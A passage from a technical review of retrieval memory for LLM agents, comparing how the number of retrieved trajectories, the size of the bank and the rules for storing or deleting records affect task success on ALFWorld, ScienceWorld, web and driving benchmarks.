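The first record makes the largest difference. For Ministral, the main model in the study, it adds 35 points on ALFWorld, and going from one record to four adds another 25. On ScienceWorld, the second record adds eight points, but the third and fourth add nothing. Success drops from 34.7% to 33.6%, which is less than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about two points over three runs).

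Ferraz and colleagues attribute the difference to what the extra records contain and how much text the model can use. An extra record helps if it shows something relevant that the others lack, and hurts if it is irrelevant or contradicts them. ALFWorld tasks share many steps, so even an imperfect match usually includes something useful, such as how to search a kitchen or put an object down. ScienceWorld tasks have less in common, so a record about growing fruit is of little use to an agent that has to test a wire.

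Failed records may also explain part of the rise on ALFWorld. The scripted expert failed 38% of its hard training tasks there, and the search does not consider the outcome. If the failures were spread evenly over the tasks, a single retrieved record would be a failure 38% of the time, while four records would all be failures only 2% of the time. On ScienceWorld, the expert succeeded on 99% of the hard tasks and 94% of the easy ones, so the first record is nearly always a success. Failed records can't be the whole explanation, because Ministral's success rate on easy ALFWorld tasks also rises, from 43.8% with one record to 63.5% with four, and the expert almost never failed those tasks.

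Whether success levels off on ScienceWorld also depends on the model. Llama and the long-context Qwen both continue to improve up to four records. The long-context Qwen's success rate doubles between one record and four, while the standard Qwen's stays at about 12%. This suggests that some models can't make good use of long prompts, even when the added examples are useful. However, the two Qwens differ in training as well as in context length. Without memory, the standard Qwen scores 29.9% on ALFWorld and the long-context Qwen 5.2%, a gap that leads Ferraz and colleagues to suspect that the standard model had seen ALFWorld tasks or close variants in training.

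In a separate test with five records, Ministral reached 67.2% on ALFWorld, but both Qwen models scored about five points lower than they had with four. The paper recommends using the highest K before success levels off or declines, which means testing several values for each combination of model and environment.

### When the bank holds the wrong tasks

The next table shows how often Ministral completed ALFWorld's hard tasks with each bank. It completed none of them without memory.

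| Bank | Static, K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | Dynamic, K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 33.9% | 48.1% | 65.0% | 34.0% | 48.4% | 55.7% |
| Hard tasks only | 33.9% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 39.9% | 48.1% | 65.6% |
| Easy tasks only | 5.5% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% | 6.6% | 9.3% |

With only easy examples, the agent's success rate stays between about 4% and 11%, however many it sees. The prompt gives it the heating command, and the examples show it how to find, carry and put down objects, but it still lacks a demonstration of a whole task with heating in the middle.

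Transfer works better from hard tasks to easy ones. With four records from the hard bank, Ministral completed 40.2% of the easy tasks, against 8.2% without memory and 63.0% with the easy bank. This makes sense because heating a potato and putting it on a table includes finding the potato and putting it down, which are most of the steps in an easy task.

Mismatched examples can help one model more than another. With four easy records, the long-context Qwen completed 34.4% of the hard ALFWorld tasks, up from 3.3% without memory, whereas Llama never got above 5% with static retrieval from the easy bank. The long-context Qwen still did far better with better-matched examples, completing 72.1% of the tasks with the hard bank and 82.0% with the full one.

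Two rows of the ScienceWorld results table are probably swapped. With two records, Ministral scored 43.5% on easy tasks with the easy bank and 24.1% with the hard bank. With four records, the published figures are 20.4% with the easy bank and 41.6% with the hard bank, although dynamic retrieval shows no such reversal. Ferraz and colleagues use one of the two rows as evidence that extra records can hurt, reporting that success on hard tasks with the hard bank falls from 18.0% to 15.4% and then 13.0% as K rises. If the rows are swapped, the last figure should be 17.7%, and there is no steady decline.

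### Searching once or at every step

Suppose an agent has to heat a mug and put it on a shelf. An example chosen at the start may be much less relevant once the agent is at the microwave holding the mug. Dynamic retrieval can replace that example with one from an episode that reached a similar point.

Early in the episode, the agent's history looks like that of any task that involves fetching a mug. After the agent takes the mug, the search may return episodes in which the next step was to carry a mug straight to a shelf, and these replace the heating example in the prompt. Ferraz and colleagues call this "context churn". The agent's earlier actions stay in the prompt, so the model has to continue a plan without seeing the examples it was based on.

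For Ministral with four records from the full bank, dynamic retrieval barely changes overall success on ALFWorld (63.8%, against a static result of 64.2%). It raises success on easy tasks by 7.1 points, to 70.6%, and lowers it on hard tasks by 9.3 points, from 65.0% to 55.7%. The exact size of the drop on hard tasks is uncertain, because it amounts to fewer than six of 61 tasks and the static result varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 5.8 points).

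For Ministral, the damage seems to come from easy records displacing hard ones partway through the task, while replacement in itself does little harm. With the hard-only bank, dynamic retrieval replaced the examples just as often but raised success on hard tasks slightly, from 62.8% to 65.6%. Replacement may be harmful by itself for some models, however. With four records from the hard bank, dynamic retrieval lowered success on hard tasks from 80.3% to 67.2% for the standard Qwen model and from 72.1% to 62.3% for the long-context version.

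On ScienceWorld, dynamic retrieval improved Ministral's success on hard tasks when the bank contained only hard tasks. With two retrieved records, success rose from 15.4% to 22.9%. With the full bank, dynamic retrieval made almost no difference on hard tasks, however many records were retrieved.

The form of the query probably matters here too. In Sarukkai and colleagues' agent, which also searches at every step, the goal and plan keep two-thirds of the weight in the similarity score throughout the episode. In Ferraz and colleagues' query, the goal is one sentence in a text that grows with every step, and a single embedding represents the whole text. The search should therefore drift more easily towards the wrong type of task. Nobody has compared the two queries directly, but an agent that searches repeatedly should probably keep the goal as a separate key.

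### What each example costs

Ferraz and colleagues also measured prompt length and running time for Ministral on ALFWorld. In the table, tokens per episode is the product of the previous two columns, and the last column is the total time divided by the number of tasks solved.

| K | Prompt tokens per step | Steps per episode | Prompt tokens per episode | Seconds for 134 tasks | Seconds per solved task |
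|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 48.0 | 23,500 | 2,770 | 462 |
| 1 | 1,852 | 34.4 | 63,700 | 2,720 | 52 |
| 2 | 3,097 | 29.8 | 92,300 | 2,928 | 43 |
| 4 | 5,598 | 25.7 | 143,900 | 3,556 | 41 |
| 5 | 6,866 | 25.0 | 171,700 | 3,658 | 41 |

Each record adds about 1,275 tokens. For an episode of $n$ steps, the total number of prompt tokens is therefore roughly

$$n\,(490 + 1275K).$$

As K rises, the prompt gets longer but the episode gets shorter. Without memory, the agent uses 48 of its 50 permitted steps on average, because it nearly always fails and runs out of steps. With four records, it needs about half as many, so the whole test takes only 28% longer even though the number of prompt tokens rises sixfold. The time per solved task hardly changes beyond two records. Ferraz and colleagues chose K = 2 for their later experiments because it gave most of the benefit with much less computation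 than K = 4.

The token count overstates the work if the system can reuse earlier computation. The intermediate results a model computes for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the system can reuse the results for the shared part, which is called prefix caching. With static retrieval, each new prompt is the previous one plus the latest action and observation, so the model has to process only the new lines. In an episode with four records, the model would process the initial prompt of more than 5,000 tokens once instead of about 26 times.

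Dynamic retrieval loses most of this saving. Ferraz and colleagues put the records in the system prompt, ahead of the episode history. When the records change, the system has to recompute them and everything after them, including the unchanged history. *AgentKVShift* (2026), a paper on reducing this recomputation, points out that reordering the memories is enough to defeat prefix caching. Moving the records to the end of the prompt would keep the history cached, but it would save little on ALFWorld, where four records account for about 5,100 of the 5,600 tokens.

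In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured how much caching saves at commercial prices. Their agents answered research questions by searching the web, with a system prompt of 10,000 tokens, about the length of eight ALFWorld records. To test without caching, they put a new identifier at the start of the prompt, so the model had to recompute all of it, much as it does when a memory block changes. Across four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, caching with the best settings for each model cut the cost by 41% to 80% and produced the first token of a reply 6% to 31% sooner. The savings depend on each provider's prices and rules. Providers typically cache only prompts above a minimum length, from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, so an ALFWorld prompt with one record might not qualify.

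### Other tests of K

Many-shot prompting, which researchers explored in 2024, puts hundreds of short examples in one prompt. Agent records are usually too long for this to be practical, since a hundred ALFWorld trajectories would take about 127,000 tokens. More recent tests with agents use far fewer records, and several find that performance peaks at two or three.

In *EchoTrail-GUI* (2025), an agent operates Android apps using trajectories from earlier exploration. Success rose with a few trajectories but declined with more, and the main experiments use two. *BrainMem* (2026) also settles on two retrieved experiences for an agent that plans a robot's tasks.

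The peak can come even earlier. In *ReasoningBank* (2025), an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% of WebArena's shopping tasks without memory and 49.7% with one retrieved experience. Success then fell to 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4% with two, three and four. This is nearly the opposite of the ALFWorld pattern, but each experience here is up to three short pieces of advice that a model extracted from an earlier episode. The agent is instructed to discuss every piece before each action, which can mean twelve pieces when it retrieves four experiences. The bank also grows during the test, so the number retrieved can affect what the agent stores as well as what it reads. The decline is suggestive but not certain, because the fall from one experience to four amounts to about ten of the 187 shopping tasks.

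Adding more examples doesn't always hurt performance so soon when they are short pieces of advice. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent did best with 20 retrieved pieces of advice, the largest number tested. It scored 53.3% when an embedding search chose them and 56.1% when a language model did. On search tasks with experience from 40 scenarios, the success rate was 23.8% higher with advice than with raw trajectories of the same experience. According to the paper, the raw trajectories were by then approaching the length at which the model's performance starts to suffer.

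*LatentMem* (2026) provides further evidence that length is part of the problem. It compresses the retrieved trajectories into a fixed-length representation before the model uses them, so a larger K takes up no more of the context, and its performance kept improving as K rose. G-Memory, an earlier memory system for teams of agents, got worse with more than three records. On a set of coding problems, its accuracy fell from 72.95% with three records to 70.25% with five.

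Choosing a better record can also help more than showing the agent additional ones. In *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), success rose by 6.2 points when the system ranked five candidates more carefully but still showed the agent only one.

Sometimes it is best to show an agent no raw trajectories. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), a 14-billion-weight Qwen model completed 72.4% of 134 ALFWorld tasks without memory, but only 20.1% with full trajectories in its prompt. A 72-billion-weight version fell from 87.3% to 69.4%. Yet trajectories can also help an agent that already completes most tasks without them. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) gave Gemma 4-31B trajectories from its own earlier attempts, and its success rate on 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 72.7% to 96.0%.

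The difference may come from how each system selects and presents its records, since some models are very sensitive to layout. Anyone choosing K should therefore include K = 0 in the comparison, and try a second layout before concluding that the examples themselves hurt performance.

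## How success changes with the size of the bank

The number of records in the bank, $N$, is chosen separately from $K$, the number the agent sees at one time. With $K = 4$, the agent reads four records whether the bank holds 50 or 50,000, so a larger bank changes only which records the search returns and leaves the prompt about the same length. Records from a larger bank are usually closer matches to the task, but each addition helps less than the last, and in some experiments success eventually falls as the bank grows.

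### Coverage

A bank is clearly too small if it contains nothing like the present task. Suppose that one kind of task makes up a share $p$ of all episodes, and that someone fills the bank with $N$ episodes chosen at random. The probability that the bank holds at least one example of that kind is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

For $p = 0.01$, the chance that the bank holds at least one record of the needed kind is 63% with 100 records, 95% with 300 and 99% with 500, so each additional record adds less than the one before. An agent that benefits from several examples of the same kind needs a larger bank, with about 775 records for a 95% chance of holding at least four.

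ALFWorld's task types are much more common than this. Heat-and-place tasks make up about 13% of the training set, so 34 random records have a 99% chance of including at least one. If success on ALFWorld keeps rising well beyond 34 records, the agent must be benefiting from something other than its first example of each type, such as more examples of the right type or examples with the right object and destination.

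Outside benchmarks, a few kinds of task are usually common and a great many are rare. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) includes a calculation for this case. Rank the items that tasks call for (facts or procedures, for instance) from most to least requested, and suppose that demand for the item at rank $i$ is proportional to $i^{-s}$, with $s > 1$. If the bank keeps the $C$ most requested items and the search always finds them, the share of demand that it cannot meet is

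$$\sum_{i>C} p_i \;\propto\; \int_C^\infty x^{-s}\,dx \;=\; \frac{C^{-(s-1)}}{s-1},$$

where the integral approximates the sum when $C$ is large. Uncovered demand therefore falls as capacity to the power $-(s-1)$. With $s = 2$, doubling the bank halves the uncovered demand. With $s = 1.5$, halving it takes a bank four times as large, and with $s = 1.1$, about a thousand times as large.

This is optimistic, because nobody knows in advance which items agents will request most. An agent that stores every episode it meets will collect many copies of the common ones. After $N$ random episodes, it has probably met the items with a probability above $1/N$, which are roughly the first $N^{1/s}$ in the ranking. Uncovered demand then falls only as $N^{-(s-1)/s}$, so with $s = 2$ the agent needs four times as many episodes to halve the uncovered demand.

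### A proposed scaling law

The same paper treats storage as one of four resources that can limit an agent with an external memory. It proposes that

$$\epsilon^\star - \epsilon_\infty \;\approx\; \max_j\, a_j\, x_j^{-\alpha_j}.$$

Here $\epsilon^\star$ is the lowest error rate any memory method of a given class can reach, and $\epsilon_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. The $x_j$ are the amounts of experience, storage, reading per task, and computation for writing and maintaining the memory, each relative to a reference amount. The constants $a_j$ and $\alpha_j$ are positive, and experiments would have to determine them. In the long-tail example above, the exponent for storage is $s-1$.

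Because of the maximum, the scarcest resource determines the error. Enlarging the bank helps until another resource becomes the limit, such as the amount of retrieved text the agent can read. Success then levels off and rises again only if the agent can also read more.

The paper's scaling curves are illustrations computed from chosen constants, and most of its measurements come from question answering. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, raising the reading limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved the score by 0.9 points when the store held an eighth of the history and by 3.8 points when it held all of it. This supports the idea that a higher reading limit helps more when the store holds more, but it gives little indication of how quickly an agent's task success should rise with the number of stored episodes.

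In one measurement, more experience made a system worse. Mem0, a conversational memory system, answered 50 fixed queries after different numbers of training dialogues. Averaged over six runs, it scored 3.2 points above the same system without that experience after 64 dialogues, but 10.4 points below it after 128 and 11.6 below after 256. The bank used fewer than 4,000 of the at least 8,192 tokens allowed, so storage was not the limit. Under the proposed law, more experience can never increase the error. But the law describes the best attainable memory method, and Mem0 may be far from that, so results from a single system can hardly refute it.

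### A bank that grows with practice

Sarukkai and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how an agent's success changes as its bank grows. Their GPT-4o-mini agent starts with a few human-provided examples, adds its own successful runs on training tasks, and then attempts separate test tasks. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks completed over five repetitions. It also shows how often the agent would succeed with only the human examples but several attempts at each task.

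| Bank and number of attempts | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples, one attempt | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| Grown bank, one attempt | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Human examples, best of two | 87 | 78 | 62 |
| Human examples, best of three | 92 | 80 | 64 |
| Human examples, best of five | 96 | 82 | 72 |

Growing the bank raises success about as much as allowing a second or third attempt. Retrying can take fewer episodes if the agent can tell when it has failed. It would then need a second attempt on only 27% of ALFWorld tasks, so the 3,500 training episodes would cover retries on about 13,000 tasks. But many real tasks give no reliable sign of failure, and in some a bad first attempt can't be undone. A bank still helps in those cases, although someone has to identify successful runs while filling it.

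Growing the bank also helped about as much as switching to a stronger model. In the paper's tables, GPT-4o-mini completed 73% of the ALFWorld tests with only the human examples and 89% with the grown bank, a gain of 16 points. GPT-4o with only the human examples completed 88%, a gain of 15 points. The paper's text attributes a 20-point gain to the bank, but that figure matches a version that also selects which runs to keep and reaches 93%. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Sarukkai and colleagues report the same rise from 73% to 89% and describe the gains as larger than those from the model upgrade. A one-point difference is too small to support that claim for the plain bank.

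Across the three environments, most of the improvement in success rate came within the first quarter of training. In ALFWorld, the success rate reached 84% after 100 training tasks, and the remaining 3,400 tasks added five points.

The agent discards failures, so it stores fewer records than the number of tasks it attempts. If it succeeded about as often in training as in testing, its bank grew from 18 records to nearly 100 after 100 tasks, and to about 3,000 by the end. Under that assumption, the success rate rose by four to five percentage points per doubling of the bank over the first 100 tasks, and by about one point per doubling after that. The 84% figure has an uncertainty of four points, which is too small to explain the slowdown.

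The 18 human examples already include three of each task type, so the early rise can't come from covering new types. However, the agent retrieves six records at a time, so at first at least three must come from other types. After 100 training tasks, the bank would hold about a dozen heat-and-place episodes, enough to fill all six places. Further growth could only replace these with closer matches, such as episodes with the same object. This would explain why success rises quickly at first and then slowly, but Sarukkai and colleagues did not test it.

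They attribute the slowdown to each new record being retrieved less often as the bank grows. If the agent retrieved all records equally often, each record would appear in 6% of searches with a bank of 100 and 0.2% with a bank of 3,000. A very good new record therefore has little effect on average success unless many tasks resemble it.

Repeated runs of the same procedure also produced banks of noticeably different quality. The model's output is partly random, and an early success can influence many later ones because the agent imitates it. Success also sometimes fell during a run, so some of the added records did harm. Because runs vary, a growth curve from a single run is weak evidence, especially when the total gain is small. On InterCode-SQL, the gain of four points is about nine of the 234 test tasks.

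Sarukkai and colleagues also used the collected experience to train a simple classifier that predicts from a task's goal and first observation whether the agent will succeed. On InterCode-SQL, with experience from 100 tasks, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 800 tasks, this rose to 77%. An agent could use such a prediction to ask for help before starting a task.

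A bank that starts empty may take a while to become useful. In *MemGuard* (2026), agents work through long sequences of tasks while a single bank grows. An agent with ReasoningBank, which stores advice extracted from earlier episodes, only gradually overtook one without memory, and MemGuard's lead was clearest late in the sequence. The paper plots cumulative averages, which include the early tasks, so the late advantage was probably larger than it looks. *From Language to Action* (2026) describes a robot agent with at most three past executions in memory. The effect of memory on success was inconclusive, but the agent made fewer tool calls on average with it. Three records can't cover many situations, but the agent may still learn from them which steps it can skip.

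### Much larger banks

Success can keep rising as the bank grows to tens of thousands of records. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents*, varied the size of a frozen bank from 500 to 10,000 successful trajectories and always retrieved ten. Their agents operate websites from screenshots. A trajectory can exceed 15,000 tokens, so a trained encoder compresses each one into eight embeddings that the model reads in place of text.

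On Google Maps tasks, success rose from 31.7% with 500 trajectories to 53.7% with 10,000. ReasoningBank, drawing on the same trajectories as text, gained less than half as much over the same range. Wu and colleagues fit their results with

$$\text{success rate} = a + b \log N,$$

in which every doubling of the bank adds the same number of points. The two Google Maps figures imply about five points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 10,000 trajectories. That may still be a bargain, since they collected 188,451 trajectories automatically for $1,972, or about one cent each. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because success can't exceed 100%. The evidence for it is also thin here. The two percentages fit a test of 41 tasks, in which case the whole improvement amounts to nine tasks.

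The contents of the bank matter as well as its size. In their wider tests, Wu and colleagues found the largest gains on tasks that share a multi-step procedure, such as searching, filtering and then choosing a result, and smaller gains on simple lookups. In a few cases memory lowered success, mainly where the bank had few trajectories for the kind of website involved, so even a large bank can hold too few examples for a particular task.

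*Mem-W* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used a similar form of compressed memory with banks of up to 50,000 trajectories. The table shows success rates for two agents on Mind2Web and on the shopping tasks of MMInA, a benchmark for agents on real websites.

| Model and test | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B, MMInA | 37.0% | 43.0% | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B, Mind2Web | 29.4% | 33.3% | 36.3% | 38.2% |
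| Qwen3-VL-4B, Mind2Web | 25.5% | 26.5% | 27.5% | 28.4% |

On MMInA, Qwen3-VL-4B's success rate rose from 35.0% with 10,000 trajectories to 39.5% with 30,000, then only to 40.0% with 50,000. Its success rate on Mind2Web rose steadily, but the percentages fit a test of 102 tasks, which would mean that each enlargement of the bank added only one successful task. The results for UI-Venus are stronger evidence that a large bank can still be worth enlarging.

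The same paper varies the number of trajectories that UI-Venus retrieves. On MMInA, success rose from 38.0% with one trajectory to 47.5% with five, and changed little with more. On Mind2Web, it rose from 28.0% with one to 39.2% with nine. Here too the gains shrink but success does not fall, unlike in several earlier tests of $K$ with text. Compression probably helps, because each extra trajectory takes only eight positions in the model's input.

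Another experiment in *Mem-W* suggests that a bank of 10,000 trajectories can be worse than none. The agent also keeps a compressed record of its current episode. With that record but no retrieved trajectories, UI-Venus completed 43.0% of the MMInA tasks, six points more than with the 10,000-trajectory bank. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues trained the compressor to supply both kinds of memory and then removed one. Still, if an experiment tests only banks of 10,000 or more, success can rise with every increase in size without showing whether the smallest bank is better than no bank.

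### Why more records can hurt

If a program only adds records, the similarity scores of the top $K$ can't fall, because the old matches remain available. A larger bank can therefore lower success only when the most similar records aren't the most useful ones.

Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) found in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* that performance peaked at an intermediate bank size, above that of the full bank, even though the retrieved lessons became steadily more similar to the task as the bank grew. A model had distilled these lessons from several attempts at each training task. To shrink the bank, they used k-means clustering to sort the lessons into a chosen number of groups with similar embeddings, then kept the lesson nearest the centre of each group. With very few lessons, performance dropped noticeably because the bank had lost essential information.

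Shen and colleagues attribute the peak to a trade-off between relevance and diversity. In a large bank, the closest matches tend to resemble one another. If a kind of task makes up 1% of episodes, a bank of 400 holds four examples of it on average, enough to supply every retrieved example when $K = 4$. With a smaller bank, some of the retrieved examples would come from other kinds of task. This usually hurts performance, but it can help if the new task needs a step that the closest matches all lack, or if those matches share a mistake.

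To test this account, they score each set of retrieved lessons by its average similarity to the task, minus a penalty for similarity among the lessons. The score's correlation with the improvement from memory was 0.25, which is in the expected direction but accounts for only about 6% of the variation in improvement between tasks.

Clustering shrinks the bank mainly by removing near-duplicates, whereas deleting lessons at random would also remove many of the rare ones and would probably hurt performance. The peak is therefore a reason to remove duplicates, but it gives little reason to collect less experience. Shen and colleagues say that the best size is difficult to determine in advance. Their alternative keeps all the lessons but groups them by concept, searches the five most relevant groups and has the language model choose among the results. This improved performance on WebShop, the simulated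 online shop, but made no clear difference on mathematics problems, perhaps because the lessons there were already varied enough.

Faulty records are another possible cause of decline, but a larger bank does not by itself make them more of a problem. Suppose 5% of records are faulty and the search is no more likely to pick them than others. With $K = 4$, the chance of retrieving at least one is 19%, whether the bank holds 100 records or 100,000. Growth makes the problem worse if the share of faulty records rises, as it can when an agent imitates a bad record and stores the result, or if the faulty records happen to look especially relevant.

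New material can also displace better material. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang et al.) compares agents that retrieve their own past trajectories with agents that can also retrieve rules inferred from them, under the same limit on retrieved text. After ten rounds of practice, Llama-4-Scout completed 20.0% of ScienceWorld test tasks with trajectories alone but only 7.2% with both, less than the 9.4% it completed without memory. Gemma 4-31B did better with both (56.3%) than with trajectories alone (51.7%). Adding rules lowered success in seven of nine combinations of model and environment. The rules may have crowded out useful trajectories or may have been wrong, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

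Outside language models, Fan, Zhang and Han (2026), in *Event-Centric World Modeling with Memory-Augmented Retrieval for Embodied Decision-Making*, report a similarly uneven pattern for a simulated drone. The drone's bank pairs encoded situations with manoeuvres, and the drone avoids obstacles by combining the manoeuvres from the five nearest entries. As the bank grew from 27,075 to 30,650 entries, the score on medium-difficulty flights rose from 22.4% to 53.2%. As the bank grew further to 49,545, the score varied between 47.4% and 55.9% with no steady trend. The score measures safe progress at each step, not whether the drone completes the flight. The drone reached its goal in all ten test flights with the smallest bank, but in only seven of ten with 30,650 entries.

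The bank's size is unlikely to explain the early jump, because it grew by only 13%. During the same period, the drone practised in harder conditions, updated its model of how situations develop and gave less weight to entries that had led to danger. Fan and colleagues also trained a version with a quarter of the original expert data. After 100 practice flights, this version scored 41.4% with only 10,064 entries in its bank, compared with 22.4% for a drone that had 27,075 expert entries and no practice.

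## Rules for adding, ranking and deleting records

The quality of a growing bank depends on which attempts the program stores and which it later removes. Sarukkai and colleagues could rely on the environment to confirm each success, but many tasks outside benchmarks provide no confirmation. Without it, the program must store every attempt, rely on a judge (a person or a language model that decides whether an attempt was good), or leave the bank unchanged.

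### Four ways to fill a bank

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared these choices for three agents, all using GPT-4o-mini. Each agent started with a small bank and worked through a long series of test tasks. After every task, a rule determined whether the new attempt was added to the bank.

EHRAgent answers 2,392 questions about hospital patients' electronic records by writing code, running it and fixing errors. It uses four memory records at a time. AgentDriver uses one memory record to plan a car's path over the next three seconds in 2,000 recorded traffic scenes. CIC-IoT Agent uses three to sort 1,200 samples of network traffic into 34 categories, nearly all of them types of attack.

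Only EHRAgent works in a loop of action and observation, since the output of its code affects what it writes next. AgentDriver makes one prediction per scene, which is compared with the path the real car took, so a bad plan never changes what the agent sees next. CIC-IoT Agent does plain classification. The results for AgentDriver and CIC-IoT Agent show how a record affects a single answer, and may not hold for tasks where one mistake leads to another.

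The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right over the whole series, with the final number of records in brackets.

| What enters the bank | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen bank) | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Every attempt | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Attempts that a model approves | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
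| Attempts that match the ground truth | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

For the first two agents, storing every new attempt gave worse results than storing none. Choosing what to store by comparing each attempt with the known correct answer, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, worked best for all three. The choice of rule made little difference for CIC-IoT Agent, whose scores with a frozen bank and an unfiltered bank differed by only three correct answers out of 1,200.

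Storing records that a model had approved nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy, but AgentDriver performed worse this way than with a frozen bank. The two agents' records were approved in different ways. EHRAgent in effect judged itself, because the program stored an attempt whenever the agent signalled that it had finished. The bank gained 1,781 records, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 1,000 of the new records must have been wrong. These may still have helped, since code that gives a wrong answer can show how to query the right tables.

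AgentDriver used a separate language model as a judge to check whether the planned path led roughly towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. The test is stricter and counts a path as a success only if it stays close to the one the real car took. A safe path that differs from the real one therefore passes the judge but fails the test, so some of the judge's apparent errors come from its different standard.

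Comparing the ground-truth rule with the frozen bank also mixes two effects, because the rule selects good records but also gives the agent more of them. For EHRAgent, it provides about ten times as many verified examples as the frozen bank. Comparing the rule with storing everything shows the effect of selection more clearly, since EHRAgent did three times as well with fewer than half as many records.

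### How errors spread

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. When a task closely resembles the one in a retrieved record, the agent tends to produce output very similar to the record's. It therefore tends to answer correctly when the record is correct and to make a similar mistake when the record is wrong.

To measure this, they compare input similarity with output similarity. For EHRAgent, input similarity is the highest cosine similarity between the embedding of the current question and those of the retrieved questions. Output similarity is the score a code-plagiarism detector gives when comparing the new code with the code in the closest record. As the memory banks grow, the running averages of both measures rise together. AgentDriver shows the same pattern with two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

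This correlation is weak evidence of copying. Similar questions tend to have similar correct answers, so the outputs could match even if the agent did not use the record. Running averages can also rise together simply because a fuller bank contains closer matches.

Xiong and colleagues ran another experiment that is more convincing because it changes the records directly. For each AgentDriver task, they kept the same retrieved example but replaced the agent's stored path with the ground-truth path. Success was higher with the corrected records from the start, and the gap widened during the test for the banks that stored everything or relied on the model's approval. They call this error propagation. The agent copies a mistake from a record, the program stores the result, and later tasks can retrieve the original record or the copy.

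With the ground-truth rule, the gap closed instead, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent's own records worked slightly better than the corrected ones. Ida (2026), in slides for a Japanese reading group (*最先端NLP勉強会2026*), suggests that some of the agent's own plans may be better examples than the reference path, which is what a human driver did and not necessarily the best path.

A simple model shows how far error propagation can go. Suppose an agent sees one record per task and fails 40% of the time if the record is sound and 80% of the time if it is faulty. If $x$ is the share of faulty records in the bank, the failure rate is

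$$e = 0.4 + 0.4x.$$

If the program stores everything, a share $e$ of the new records is faulty, so in the long run $x = e$, which gives a failure rate of 67%. Now suppose a judge accepts every success and a share $f$ of the failures. The bank then settles where

$$x = \frac{f e}{(1-e) + f e}.$$

For $f = 0.5$, this gives $x = 0.38$ and a failure rate of 55%. A perfect judge, with $f = 0$, lowers the rate to 40%. Under these made-up numbers, a judge that catches half the failures prevents less than half the damage, because the failures it misses cause others. The model omits the benefit of closer matches in a larger bank, which can outweigh the damage, as it evidently did for EHRAgent.

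### How good the judge has to be

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the study, also titled *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. Ida reports its results with three model judges: GPT-4o-mini, the somewhat stronger GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-4.1-mini fine-tuned on 300 attempts labelled as right or wrong.

The revised study adds an artificial agent, RegAgent, which is given a list of numbers $x$ and has to predict $y = w^\top x$ without knowing the weights $w$. A prediction counts as a success if it is within 1 of the correct value, and the ground-truth rule accepts only these predictions. The judges use looser limits of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2.

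| What enters the bank | RegAgent | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen bank) | 67.5% | 16.8% | 40.1% | 71.5% |
| Every attempt | 55.5% | 13.1% | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Approved by first judge | 63.2% | 26.2% | 36.9% | 74.0% |
| Approved by second judge | 65.8% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 68.8% |
| Approved by third judge | 67.4% | 34.7% | 47.4% | 79.5% |
| Matches the ground truth | 71.0% | 38.5% | 51.0% | 85.4% |

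Better judges generally led to better results, but a growing bank did not always outperform a frozen one. AgentDriver's growing bank matched its frozen bank with the second judge and beat it only with the fine-tuned one. RegAgent's growing bank did not match its frozen bank until the third judge was used. EHRAgent improved even with the weakest judge, perhaps because its frozen bank was so poor that almost any additional working code helped.

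The figures for CIC-IoT Agent differ greatly from those in the first version. Its accuracy with the ground-truth rule is now 85.4% instead of 63.3%, so the set-up or the scoring must have changed. The main rules rank in the same order in both versions, apart from small differences in the first, but the size of the effect for this agent is uncertain.

Ida doubts that fine-tuning a judge on 300 examples would take little effort for every task, particularly where people can't easily say what a correct answer is. Anyone with 300 labelled attempts could also put the correct ones straight into a frozen bank. It would be useful to compare this with fine-tuning a judge, since the frozen banks for the three real tasks held at most 180 records.

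### Two rules for deletion

A program can also delete records already in the bank. Xiong and colleagues test one deletion rule based on how often the agent retrieves a record and another based on how well the agent does when it sees the record.

The first rule counts the retrievals $F_i$ of record $i$ during the latest period and deletes the record if

$$F_i \le \alpha.$$

For EHRAgent, the period is 200 tasks and $\alpha = 0$, so the program deletes any record that the agent did not retrieve during those tasks. The agent makes four retrievals per task, or 800 per period, so at most 800 records can pass the test, however long the agent runs. For the other two agents, the period is 300 tasks, and the program keeps only records retrieved at least twice in that period.

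The second rule uses the judge. If the agent has retrieved record $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, and $\Phi_m$ is the judge's score for the task in which it did so for the $m$-th time, the average usefulness of the record is

$$U_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{m=1}^{n_i} \Phi_m.$$

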